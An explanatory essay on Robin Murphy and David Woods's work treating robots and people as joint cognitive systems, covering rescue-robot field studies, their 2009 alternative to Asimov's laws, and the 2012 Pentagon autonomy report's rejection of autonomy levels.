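# Robin Murphy and David Woods on robots as joint cognitive systems with humans

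## How the collaboration began: rescue robots and cognitive engineering, 2001 to 2004

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, works on robots for disaster response, such as small machines that can enter a collapsed building where a person cannot. David D. Woods, a cognitive systems engineer at Ohio State University, studies how people think and work alongside machines in demanding settings such as nuclear control rooms and emergency medicine. Both hold that a robot is part of a larger unit that includes the people who send it out, operate it and meet it, and that engineers should design and judge the whole unit. They made that case together in a 2009 essay on responsible robotics, and both worked on a 2012 Pentagon report on autonomy. Woods had the theory by the mid-1980s, Murphy reached a similar position through fieldwork, and their lines of work came together in 2001.

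### The joint cognitive system

Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed in 1983 that a person and a machine can form a single thinking system. Two years later, Woods worked out the implications for design in *Cognitive Technologies*. He defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. People and some computer programs are cognitive systems. A joint cognitive system is a combination of the two, treated as one unit.

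Woods considered an imaginary expert program that diagnoses problems. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for, then accepts or overrides its solution. Builders of such programs ask whether the answers are usually right, but Woods examined the effect on the user, who has to fetch data for the machine and filter out its mistakes, with little help in doing either. The user also remains responsible for the outcome, but can only accept or override the solution. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, the user may accept the machine's solutions whatever the circumstances. Or the user may find reasons to reject all of them. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. He pointed out that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

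He therefore proposed a different yardstick. The "system" is the person plus the machine, and a good one performs better than either could alone.

How well a person and a machine perform together depends on more than the quality of the machine. Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin had modeled an automatic detector that raises alerts and a person who then checks them. The detector has a sensitivity, meaning how well it separates faults from sound cases, and a threshold for raising an alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one case in 100 is a real fault. With a low threshold, the detector flags 95% of the faults and 10% of the sound cases, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. If the threshold is raised until the detector flags 1% of the sound cases, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions it will catch about 73% of the faults, and about 42% of its alerts will be real. The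 detector's sensitivity is the same in both settings, but the person checking the alerts has a very different job. Sorkin and Woods found that the pair could do better or worse than the machine alone, depending on the threshold, the person's workload and how the person monitored.

The same reasoning explains why replacing a person with a machine changes the rest of the work. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) gives the example of unmanned aircraft, which carry no crew but need several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, describes a generalization that Woods and Hollnagel named the Law of Stretched Systems: people soon use any improvement to work faster or harder, so the system ends up at its limit again.

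In Hollnagel and Woods's later definition, as Sanderson reports it, a joint cognitive system can consist of one cognitive system plus the objects or rules it uses in its work. A firefighter with a printed search procedure would qualify. This breadth is useful for analysis, but the definition doesn't settle where the system ends. An analyst has to decide whether to include the robot's manufacturer or the agency that wrote the procedure, and that choice affects who looks responsible when something goes wrong.

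### Literal-minded machines

Woods and Hollnagel resisted treating a robot as simply another member of the team because of a difference between machines and people that they called Norbert's Contrast, after Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had warned that automatic machines would carry out their instructions literally, even if the person giving them had meant something else. Sanderson quotes Woods and Hollnagel as saying that artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens.

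A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches its actual surroundings. Suppose a robot's map shows a clear corridor, but the ceiling has since collapsed. The robot will stop or go around if its designers foresaw blocked corridors. But if the floor has instead become unsafe in a way that none of its sensors register, it will drive on as before. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a system performs well in expected conditions and fails abruptly outside them. A person may not know what is wrong with the floor either, but can notice that the building looks odd and become wary.

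Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, presented the contrast as one of a set of laws governing cognitive work. "Laws" is a strong word, since he and his colleagues inferred them from case studies in power generation, aviation, critical care and other fields, and they don't include failure rates. Sanderson treats them as guides to what an analyst should look for. Woods and Hollnagel conceded that designers seem free to ignore the laws, though they can't escape the consequences. The contrast is also a matter of degree, since engineers can teach a machine to recognize more situations. The narrower point that matters for Murphy and Woods is that some situations will always fall outside those the designers covered, and a person will have to notice when one occurs.

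### Robots in the rubble

Murphy's evidence came from disasters and drills. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, she and other researchers took small remote-controlled robots to the World Trade Center site to search spaces in the debris. Jennifer Casper and Murphy analyzed data from the response and published 17 findings and 11 recommendations in 2003. It was the first study of how people and robots worked together in a real rescue. Among other things, they called for interfaces that help an operator perceive through the robot, and for studies of how to organize the group around it and of users' confidence in it. Because the study analyzed a single disaster after the fact and had no comparison group, it could show which problems arose but not how often they would arise elsewhere.

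Jennifer Burke, working with Murphy, Michael Coovert and Dawn Riddle, studied a 16-hour rescue exercise in Miami in which the operators again drove robots by remote control. They coded the communication between each operator and the rest of the search team. Operators spent significantly more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving. They struggled to fit the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and made up for it by talking to teammates there, who supplied some of the information the robot was supposed to provide.

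In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the blog of her rescue-robotics center, CRASAR, Murphy recalled that the robots of the time moved, communicated and sensed badly, but that the limiting factor was "the horrible mismatch between the robots and the human cognitive abilities". She added that interfaces were only part of the problem, and that roboticists were working from wrong assumptions about how people deal with robots. This is her retrospective judgment, and neither study ranked interaction against factors such as battery life or traction. The Miami result supports a weaker claim, that a robot that climbs better will not save operators much time if they spend most of it trying to understand what they are looking at.

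Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe a later European trial in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*. In January 2011, professional first responders used remote-controlled robots to explore a mock tunnel accident at the Dortmund fire department's training center. Three of them attempted a 15-minute exploration with one model, and two of those runs ended early, after 10 and 13 minutes. The users spent about half their time navigating, a different balance from Miami. On whiteboard sketches, they placed most objects within a meter of their true position. The researchers found it hard to explain why driving was so difficult for people who knew so well where things were. Three users is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a good mental map of the site doesn't by itself make a robot easy to handle.

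The Dortmund work also illustrates coordination cost, the time, attention and staff needed to keep people and machines working together. In a July 2011 exercise, Kruijff and colleagues ran 45-minute missions with one ground robot and one small aircraft, both fully remote-controlled. Each mission took six people: a commander, an operator for each robot, a mission specialist and two safety directors.

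### The 2001 study

On September 29, 2001, eighteen days after the attacks, Murphy gave a talk on the World Trade Center robots at a workshop on human-robot interaction at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo. Jean Scholtz of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, and Vladimir Lumelsky of the National Science Foundation (NSF) had commissioned the study behind the workshop. Murphy co-chaired the study, and Woods sat on its seven-person steering committee. Rogers and Murphy's *Final Report for DARPA/NSF Study on Human-Robot Interaction* lists two papers by Woods among the materials that participants supplied, including *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players*, which he wrote with Klaus Christoffersen.

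Fifty-six people attended for a day and a half, and nine more joined by video from DARPA headquarters. Scholtz told them at the start that the aim was more to generate questions than to answer them. The organizers split those on site into six groups, each mixing roboticists with psychologists and others from outside robotics, and the Washington participants made a seventh. The groups first discussed the issues in the field and then drew up research plans. The findings are therefore the opinions of about 65 specialists rather than the results of experiments.

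Burke, Murphy and colleagues reached several conclusions in *Final Report for the DARPA/NSF Interdisciplinary Study on Human–Robot Interaction* that are close to what Woods had written in 1985. They complained that engineers had designed robots from the robot's point of view, and that some systems needed two operators for each machine. Each discipline measured the performance of either the algorithm or the human, and the study's participants wanted new measures for the combined system. They also asked who is responsible when a robot fails, and how the answer should shape the interface. They thought researchers had barely explored how people and robots adapt and recover from failure.

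They proposed describing a human-robot team by the ratio of people to robots, their spatial relationship and who holds authority over whom, but noted that the ratio alone gives little idea of how the team coordinates. They also wanted researchers to get field experience, which few besides Murphy could have had at a disaster of that scale. They concluded that the disciplines differed so much in vocabulary and method that joint research would not happen without sustained funding. Two funding agencies had convened them, but the complaint about vocabulary also reflected their own experience, since the disciplines had just read the same list of issues in quite different ways.

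### Coordination and "Murphy's Law"

In May 2004, David Woods, James Tittle, Magnus Feil and Axel Roesler published *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* in a special issue of an engineering journal. They argued that developers of autonomous machines underestimate how much those machines will need to coordinate with people in complex operations. They attributed the difficulty to machines being brittle and literal-minded, and to a basic asymmetry in coordination, which people are good at and machines are not.

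Woods was also studying what coordination demands of people. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), with Woods as fourth author, extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, highway driving and football coaching. Klein and colleagues call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on the other. Each party must be able to predict the others reasonably well and to redirect them. The parties also need common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Common ground wears away as events move on, so people keep testing and repairing it. Joint activity also depends on the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement that everyone will help keep the coordination going and warn the others before dropping out.

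Their best illustration is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. If Alice has really agreed to lead, she slows down, avoids clever shortcuts and watches her mirror. If a third person set it up and Bob isn't sure that she agreed, a few turns down side streets may persuade him that she is lost, and he stops following her. Then she starts circling back to look for him. A robot in the lead car may know the route perfectly, but unless someone has built in the equivalent of watching the mirror, it won't slow down for Bob or detect that he has gone, so Bob has to do the coordinating for both of them.

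That work takes effort even between people. IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, describe it as monitoring, anticipating and redirecting the other party while keeping one's own actions easy to observe, predict and direct. People switch to less demanding forms of coordination when they are busy and more thorough ones when they have time. Coordination with a robot is more rigid, so the human has to make more of the effort, often when they have the least attention to spare.

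Woods and colleagues listed the areas where designers would have to do something new. Two are human roles. The problem holder is the person whose problem the robot is meant to help solve, such as a rescue commander, and the robot handler looks after the machine itself. The two roles communicated differently in the July 2011 exercise in Dortmund, where the commander mostly passed on what the team knew about the site, while the ground robot's operator announced what the robot would do next. A display that serves one may be useless to the other. Remote perception was also on the list, because camera views are ambiguous and an operator may be unable to tell from the picture whether the robot will fit through a gap. Woods and his colleagues also wanted tools that let people see what a robot is about to do and what it might do if things change, so that it surprises them less. The last item was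 responsibility within the team.

Woods and his colleagues also gave one regularity a half-joking name, "(Robin) Murphy's Law". Kruijff and colleagues reproduce its wording. Paraphrased, the law is that any deployed robot will be less autonomous than intended, and that this will create or worsen a lack of ways to coordinate with the problem holders. Armed Forces Journal credits the law to Murphy herself and traces it to multiple studies of search-and-rescue operations. She was not an author of the 2004 paper, so Woods and his colleagues probably formulated the published law from her experience.

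The second half of the law is more interesting, because engineers already know that prototypes disappoint. Designers who expect a robot to cross rubble on its own have little reason to build good manual controls, or a display that shows why it has stopped. When the robot gets stuck, someone has to take over with whatever controls exist. A team aiming for less autonomy might have built better ones.

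The law covers any deployment, but it comes with no count of how many deployments met their target and how many missed it. It also depends on what the target was, because a robot that its makers always meant to be driven by hand cannot fall short in this sense. The robots at the World Trade Center and in Miami were remote-controlled, so those studies are good evidence that the means of coordination were missing, but weaker evidence that a shortfall in autonomy was the cause. Kruijff and colleagues add a second way to reach the same result, in which the robot has autonomy but people don't use it. Drawing on their own user studies and a colleague's account of Fukushima, they report that an operator who is unsure what a robot will do tends not to delegate to it and goes back to remote control, however capable the robot is.

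More than twenty years later, researchers at Woods's university are still working on the same design problem. IJtsma and Hargis, both at Ohio State, revised their paper in November 2026, and they still describe autonomous systems as often brittle and literal-minded. They propose a modeling tool for the early stages of design. It represents a mission as a network in which functions, such as searching a room, use and produce resources, such as an image of that room. Other nodes represent the work of coordinating. For instance, an operator's awareness of the robot's battery level is a resource that somebody has to keep up to date. Designers can run the network forward in time to see when the coordination work that Woods and his co-authors wrote about piles up, before anyone builds a robot. IJtsma and Hargis offer the tool for exploring designs, not validating them, so it doesn't test Murphy's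 Law.

Murphy put the 2004 paper to use at once. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human–Robot Interaction*, their editorial for the special issue, Murphy and Rogers (2004) borrowed its three viewpoints on a human-robot system. The roboticist is concerned with making and programming robots, the cognitive engineer with how people adapt to technology, and the problem holder with whether the technology solves the problem. Murphy and Rogers wanted the new field to combine the three. They applied the scheme to the articles in the issue and found that nearly all of them took the roboticist's view. Even in the most human-centered article, the robot's needs and constraints dominated. They expected that as research matured and robots became more capable, the system would become "the true focus", rather than the human or the robot.

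## The 2009 essay: responsibility, roles and transfer of control

Murphy and Woods made their own case for focusing on the system in "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics", a short essay in the July/August 2009 issue of the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. They criticized the rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories in 1942. An Asimov robot may not injure a person or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey people unless doing so would break that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the others. In most of the stories, the robots apply the rules logically and still do the wrong thing, because the situation needs finer judgment than the rules can supply.

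Asimov built his plots on those gaps, as Woods pointed out in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), a press release about the essay. The South Korean government nevertheless drew up a charter of robot ethics in 2007 that an official said would reflect Asimov's laws, according to Hedlund and Persson's *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (2024). Murphy and Woods wanted roboticists to resist pressure to adopt Asimov's laws, and proposed three alternative laws that put the responsibility on people.

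### From a text message to three laws

Murphy described on the CRASAR blog how the essay came about. Woods had texted her to stop whatever she was doing and read *Moral Machines*, a new book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen about teaching robots right from wrong. She got it the next day. She thought the book made a strong, though unintended, case that Asimov would get sued if he manufactured robots. She drafted a set of alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods responded with ideas, many examples of how autonomy and automation fail, and what she called "way better prose".

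Murphy insisted on exactly three laws, each matching one of Asimov's, because she wanted to make her point within his literary convention. Woods was less attached to the format, and Murphy reported agreeing with him that anyone who really wants laws would do better to start over. So neither regarded the three as a finished code, and in the essay they offered them to stimulate debate. Matching Asimov's laws committed them to a law about robots protecting themselves, and they had to fit the transfer of control between people and machines, which matters far more to their argument, into a condition attached to that law.

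### Functional and operational morality

Murphy and Woods took their central distinction, between functional and operational morality, from the book that had annoyed them. Functional morality is the assumption that the robot itself has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. Operational morality is the link between what a robot does, or fails to do, and the decisions of the people who invent, build, commission, deploy and handle it. Asimov's laws are based on functional morality and leave out operational morality.

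Murphy's blog post has an example of the confusion that can follow. She once heard a researcher tell the press that a robot satisfied Asimov's first law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, including people, and would presumably have avoided a radiator too. It makes more sense to ask who decided that a heat sensor was good enough for the places where the robot would work, and who told the public that it was safe, than to ask whether the robot obeyed a moral rule, since it could not tell people from other heat sources.

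Murphy and Woods pointed out that a robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. They found it hard to imagine this changing unless robots gained a status like that of corporations. After an accident, the people affected will look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Blame can be misplaced, though, and Murphy and Woods noted that manufacturers and organizations still commonly cite "human error" even when the system was running on its own at the time.

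Their deeper argument concerns accountability, which they described as a cycle. People know that others may ask them to explain a decision, and that they will face consequences if others don't find the explanation good enough. This knowledge influences their next decision. To be a moral agent, a robot would have to take part in this cycle itself. A robot's log of sensor readings may help somebody explain an accident, but the robot has nothing at stake if nobody accepts the explanation. Murphy and Woods added that moral agency depends on more than the robot's own abilities, because other people would also have to treat it as owing them an explanation.

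Hedlund and Persson reach a similar conclusion with a more traditional argument. They argue that responsibility requires the ability to make a difference and an awareness of what one is doing, and that current robots lack both. On their account, a sufficiently aware machine might be responsible. Murphy and Woods made a stronger claim, that the links of accountability and liability to people will remain important however far autonomy advances. This is plausible even if robots become legal persons, because somebody will still have decided to build and deploy them. Corporations are legal persons, and investigators still ask what particular managers knew. But the claim doesn't settle how strong these links will be, or how to divide the blame among a dozen people who each made a small decision.

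### Making the whole work system safe

Murphy and Woods replace the rule against harm with a rule that nobody may deploy a robot unless the human-robot work system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This system consists of the robot and its operators, procedures and setting. A robot with excellent brakes can be part of an unsafe system if its operator is exhausted or nobody has planned for the radio failing.

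Radio failure was one of Murphy and Woods's main examples. Nobody can predict where a robot will lose its signal, yet robots of the time often had no reliable built-in response, such as returning to base when the link drops or stopping when satellite positioning fails. Murphy and Woods argued that designers can't escape responsibility by calling an event unpredictable, because disturbances are virtually certain even when their details can't be predicted.

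This is the central idea of resilience engineering, the study and design of systems that can adapt to disturbances nobody foresaw in detail. Resilience requires more than a single fallback. Returning to base is sensible for a robot in an intact building, but could be dangerous if the floor behind it has given way. The people in charge therefore need a way to notice when the fallback no longer suits the situation.

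Murphy and Woods also recommended more ordinary measures. Robots should carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, so that engineers investigating an accident or debugging can trace what the machine was doing when something went wrong. Each project should have a formal safety plan and contingency checklists, which can be useful even if they are short. Murphy and Woods praised robot competitions that insisted on safe operating areas, emergency plans and safety officers. They criticized university research groups that preferred to act first and apologize later. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas.

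One objection is that "highest standards" is too vague to apply. Taken literally, it would forbid any robot that could still be made safer, including an imperfect one that could reach a trapped person today. Murphy and Woods gave no method for weighing the danger of deploying such a robot against the danger of waiting. They also combined legal and ethical requirements in the phrase "legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) criticized a British text, *Principles of Robotics* (2016), for the same problem, arguing that it should separate what the law already requires from the ethical demands it adds. *Principles of Robotics* also treats humans as the responsible agents, but it calls for compliance with existing law only "as far as is practicable", which is less demanding and probably easier to check.

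The rest of the essay makes the phrase easier to apply. An inspector can check whether a robot has a recorder and whether the safety plan covers a lost signal. For everything else, Murphy and Woods suggested that developers imagine what a group of experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, would write after an accident about the robot's safety and the team's professionalism. Professions often judge conduct this way, by what competent colleagues would have done. This test works best for familiar hazards, since colleagues may not agree about new ones, and it gives little help to a commander who must decide within five minutes. Asimov's version is no clearer. Hedlund and Persson note that scholars have long found "harm" too vague to use without further specification.

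### Roles instead of obedience

Murphy and Woods proposed replacing Asimov's rule of obedience with a rule that a robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. They called this ability responsiveness, and thought it might matter more to human-robot interaction than autonomy does. A hospital robot that can only follow a fixed route has little autonomy, but it still meets patients, nurses and visitors in the corridor. Is it enough for the robot not to hit them, or should it acknowledge them somehow, perhaps by nodding its camera?

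A person's role affects whether and how the robot responds. It might ignore a hacker completely. If someone gives an order beyond their authority, it might ask them to have a superior confirm it. A police robot might warn a person who is interfering with it. Strangers may need ordinary speech, while a trained team can coordinate through gestures and body position. People also have to be able to tell what the robot can do. Murphy and Woods asked whether a bystander would realize that a robot in a public place had a two-way communication link for reporting a fire.

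The Ohio State University release narrowed the idea to a robot that accepts a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people. Hedlund and Persson use it similarly. They rewrite Asimov's laws as responsibilities of AI developers and, drawing on Murphy and Woods, restrict obedience to "authorised humans". The rule against harm should already exclude a hacker's orders, but hackers are good at hiding their intentions, so the harm may not be apparent in time. Checking who gave an order doesn't require the machine to foresee the order's consequences. But this version still treats communication as orders and obedience, which Murphy and Woods were trying to avoid. In their version, the robot may still have to answer a frightened visitor who has no authority over it.

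The role rule is in tension with Murphy and Woods's criticism of Asimov, whose rule against harm they had dismissed partly because robots couldn't reliably recognize people or interpret a scene. Telling a nurse from a visitor is harder than recognizing that someone is a person. They acknowledged that responsiveness would take significant research, but still described their laws as more feasible than Asimov's with existing technology. That is fair for the deployment rule, which needs no new technology, but it was true of the role rule mainly where designers could fix the roles beforehand, for instance by giving each member of a rescue team a separate login.

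### Self-protection and the transfer of control

The third law, the most complicated, proposed giving a robot enough situated autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the rules on deployment and roles. Situated autonomy is enough self-direction to act sensibly in the situation at hand, within limits that people have set. Transfers of control between machine and human can be smooth or what Murphy and Woods called "bumpy". They noted that human-factors researchers had already linked bumpy transfers to failures in other automated systems.

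Murphy and Woods found it odd that so many expensive robots couldn't look after themselves. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner detects stairs, yet designers of military and bomb-disposal robots often left all safety to a remote operator. That operator might be tired or overloaded, and was working with a time delay and a poor interface. Murphy and Woods compared this to expecting an astronaut on another planet to ask mission control for permission to duck.

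The remedy began in the 1960s with guarded motion, in which a person drives the robot but onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit, unless the person explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s roboticists had developed this into reflexes that a robot could carry out on its own. Murphy and Woods suspected that cost was the main reason so few robots had them. The reflexes need extra sensors, and customers tend to be too confident that nothing unusual will happen.

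An invented example shows how much an onboard reflex can matter. A remotely driven robot is moving toward a drop at 1 meter per second. The video takes 0.5 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 1 second to react, and the stop command takes another 0.5 seconds to travel back. The robot therefore covers 2 meters before it starts braking. With an onboard reflex that takes 0.1 seconds, it covers only 0.1 meters before braking. Training could shorten the operator's reaction time, but the signal delay alone accounts for 1 meter. Without the reflex, the operator would have to drive at 5 centimeters per second to keep the distance down to 0.1 meters.

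Suppose the reflex works and the robot stops at the edge, but its microphone picks up a voice from below. Someone may then want the robot to go over. Woods raised this possibility in the Ohio State University release, where he said that a robot shouldn't drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge". The rescue commander, as the problem holder, is in the best position to decide whether reaching the survivor is worth losing the robot. The robot handler knows whether the robot could survive the fall and whether it might land on somebody. A sensible arrangement would have the commander make the decision and the handler carry it out through a deliberate override. A medic nearby might have the authority to stop the robot but not to send it over.

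The handover also has to be designed. If the handler is still pushing the joystick forward when the override takes effect, the robot will lurch over the edge before anyone has checked what is underneath. A smoother system would show why the robot stopped, require the joystick to return to neutral, and only then accept the new command.

Murphy and Woods thought the human should not always be able to override the machine. They cited aircraft with envelope protection, software that keeps the plane within the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. When there is very little time to react, the pilot may not be allowed to override some of the software's commands. They expected designers to identify in advance which situations call for a transfer of control, and in which situations the robot has better information or is more capable than the person, because of signal delay or better sensing.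 In the ledge example, the robot has the advantage while approaching the edge. Once it has stopped, the delay matters much less, and the commander has information the robot lacks about why going over might be worthwhile.

Who is responsible for a fall depends on how it happened. If the manufacturer left out a drop sensor to save money, the manufacturer has to explain that choice, and perhaps the agency that bought the robot for work in damaged buildings does too. If the commander knowingly ordered the descent, the commander is responsible. A handler who overrode the reflex because the display made a deep shaft look like a shallow step shares responsibility with whoever designed the display. If the software allowed no override, blaming the handler for not using one would be unfair, and a version of the double-bind Woods had described in 1985. Investigators would need the recorder to tell these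 cases apart. The essay gives no formula for dividing responsibility, but it makes clear that investigators should consider other people as well as the robot's operator.

### More autonomy, more coordination

Murphy and Woods argued that as a robot gains autonomy and authority, it has to take part in more sophisticated forms of coordination. A robot that only obeys a joystick has to work with only one person, who makes all the decisions. Once it can choose its own route, other people need to be able to predict where it will go, and it will meet people whom its operator isn't watching. If it can refuse a command, it needs a way to make the refusal understood and to hand the problem to someone with the authority to resolve it.

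Murphy and Woods's laws center on people but call for more capable robots than many engineers were building, which the two found ironic. They based their argument on experience with automation in other fields and reported no measurements of their own. The argument also leaves open whether total human effort rises. A robot could need more complicated coordination but only once an hour, and its operator might well prefer that to driving it continuously.

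### Do the laws still require a moral robot?

Later writers have often grouped the two sets of laws together. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* lists Murphy and Woods's directly after Asimov's. A notice of a 2016 article, IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap*, states that both sets assume a robot can make moral decisions, but that those decisions are grounded in the interdependence of human and machine.

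This misdescribes what Murphy and Woods believed. They criticized Asimov for making that assumption, and their deployment rule governs what people do. Hedlund and Persson correctly read them as placing responsibility for robot safety on humans. The point about interdependence is also close to Murphy and Woods's own view, since they wrote that even capable robots exist in a web of social and cognitive relationships.

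The criticism applies more strongly to the wording of the rule on roles, which makes the robot the one that "must respond". Designers can settle many responses in advance, and a robot that checks a list of authorized users isn't making a moral decision. But suppose an injured stranger begs a police robot to stop blocking a doorway, and the designers never considered the case. The stranger has no authority over the robot, yet ignoring the plea could be terrible. Either the robot works out an appropriate response, which starts to look like functional morality, or it hands the decision to a person. Murphy and Woods's emphasis on transfer of control favors the handover, which works only if someone with the right authority is available and can understand the situation in time to act.

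## The 2012 Pentagon report and the case against levels of autonomy

Murphy and Woods wrote the 2009 essay for other roboticists. Soon afterwards they could put the same ideas to the US military, which had rushed drones and bomb-disposal robots into Iraq and Afghanistan. Murphy and James Shields co-chaired a 12-member task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and Woods was a member. The task force published its findings in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The report cites Murphy and Woods's work several times, but all twelve members endorsed the text, so readers can't credit any particular sentence to either of them.

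The task force defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. This definition covers anything that people delegate to the machine. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole aircraft autonomous, because the aircraft may hold its altitude by itself while a person decides where the camera points.

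The task force also said that all autonomous systems are "joint human-machine cognitive systems", Woods's idea from the 1980s. It wanted commanders to understand that no system is fully autonomous, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".

It also assured them that humans supervise every autonomous system "at some level". This is true partly because the phrase is so broad. Supervision could mean holding a joystick or having set the software's limits a year earlier. A commander can't tell from the assurance whether anyone will be able to step in when something goes wrong.

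### A report in favor of more autonomy

The task force wanted the military to use more autonomy. Its terms of reference, presented in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, June 2012), asked it to find opportunities for "more aggressive application of autonomy". It concluded that automatic takeoff and landing, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost signal were proven, but that the services were underusing them. It blamed poor design, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust. No unmanned system had completed formal operational testing before the military sent it into the field, and troops often first learned to use one in combat.

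Soldiers' small drones were one missed opportunity. Each often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the raw video, but the task force thought existing software could let a single part-time operator run several.

Elsewhere the report was more cautious about such ratios. Citing a 2010 chapter by Murphy and Jennifer Burke, it warned against the "Air Traffic Control Metaphor Fallacy", the idea that one person can run many drones because one controller can manage many airplanes. Each airplane has a pilot, who deals with an engine failure while the controller manages the other traffic. A drone operator has to do both jobs, and may need to switch from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft. In one DARPA program, one operator had controlled four aircraft under normal conditions, but the program hadn't explored serious failures.

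As a hypothetical example, suppose each drone needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, and that these moments are independent. With four drones, two or more will need attention at once about 1.4% of the time. With eight, the figure is about 5.7%, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the overlap. Jamming or bad weather could increase it further by affecting several drones together. A part-time operator might still be realistic for cheap drones that can land themselves, but the task force didn't state that condition.

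### Why the task force rejected levels

Levels of autonomy are scales that rank machines by how independently they act. Near the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer may suggest an action and carry it out if the person agrees, and at the top it acts alone. Many of these scales derive from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s.

The task force accepted that Sheridan's levels could describe who was doing what at a given moment. It objected that the military had turned them into development roadmaps, as if engineers should build a vehicle at one level and then work on the next.

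The Defense Science Board task force thought it misleading to assign a vehicle one level of autonomy for a whole mission, because its functions can be at different levels at the same time. A drone might hold its altitude without help and follow waypoints that the operator can move, but leave the choice of target to a person. This combination may also change during the mission, for example if the signal drops.

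The task force also thought that levels made developers concentrate on the computer. A roadmap may call for a drone that can plan its own route, but leave out the display that would let a commander confirm that the drone is still pursuing the right objective. When a gap like this appears in the field, the service adds staff to fill it. The task force also believed that levels increased commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy.

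Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, added the more basic objection that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, or self-direction, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were capable of more independent action than their engineers allowed, and a sizable team micromanaged them because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and his colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite problem is over-trust, where a machine has a lot of freedom but little competence. A single scale of autonomy can't distinguish between these two problems.

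They also reported that the task force had unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. Woods was one of the article's four authors, so the article develops the task force's case but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Three views in place of levels

The task force proposed examining each design in three ways. The first is to ask who performs each cognitive function at each rank. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans and replans the mission, and a commander assesses the overall situation and prepares for contingencies. Most of the automation was at the lowest rank. Commanders' staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software suits that kind of problem. A scale that rates the vehicle wouldn't reveal this opportunity, because the commander's planning isn't part of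 the vehicle.

Designers then ask how the division of work changes during a mission. Software might plan the route before takeoff, a person might take over when a new target appears, and the drone might land itself. The task force found that developers had put most of their effort into the parts of a mission that go as planned.

The last view consists of five trade-offs. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what a system does, but any trade-off that designers ignore can pop the balloon.

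| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions, and resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking thoroughly that it still fits | The system gets locked into the wrong plan |
| Impact | Concentrating decisions and action in one unit, and spreading them across several | Coordination costs too much |
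| Perspectives | A detailed local view, and a wide view of the whole area | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

### The trade-offs in drone operations

The task force illustrated fitness with the growth of drone surveillance. The original plans assumed 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it was not uncommon for one orbit to need 170 people to support it. At that rate, 20 orbits would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450. The growth resembles Woods and Hollnagel's Law of Stretched Systems, because commanders used the new capability up to its limit and left little spare for surprises. Higher demand helps explain why the total grew, but it is a weaker explanation for why a single orbit needed 170 people. The task force didn't estimate how many fewer people a better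 design would have needed.

The Predator drone also showed what can happen when designers neglect perspectives. It collected so much more data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The 5% figure is less damning than it sounds, because soldiers have no use for hours of video of an empty road. A more informative measure would be how much of the data they needed reached them.

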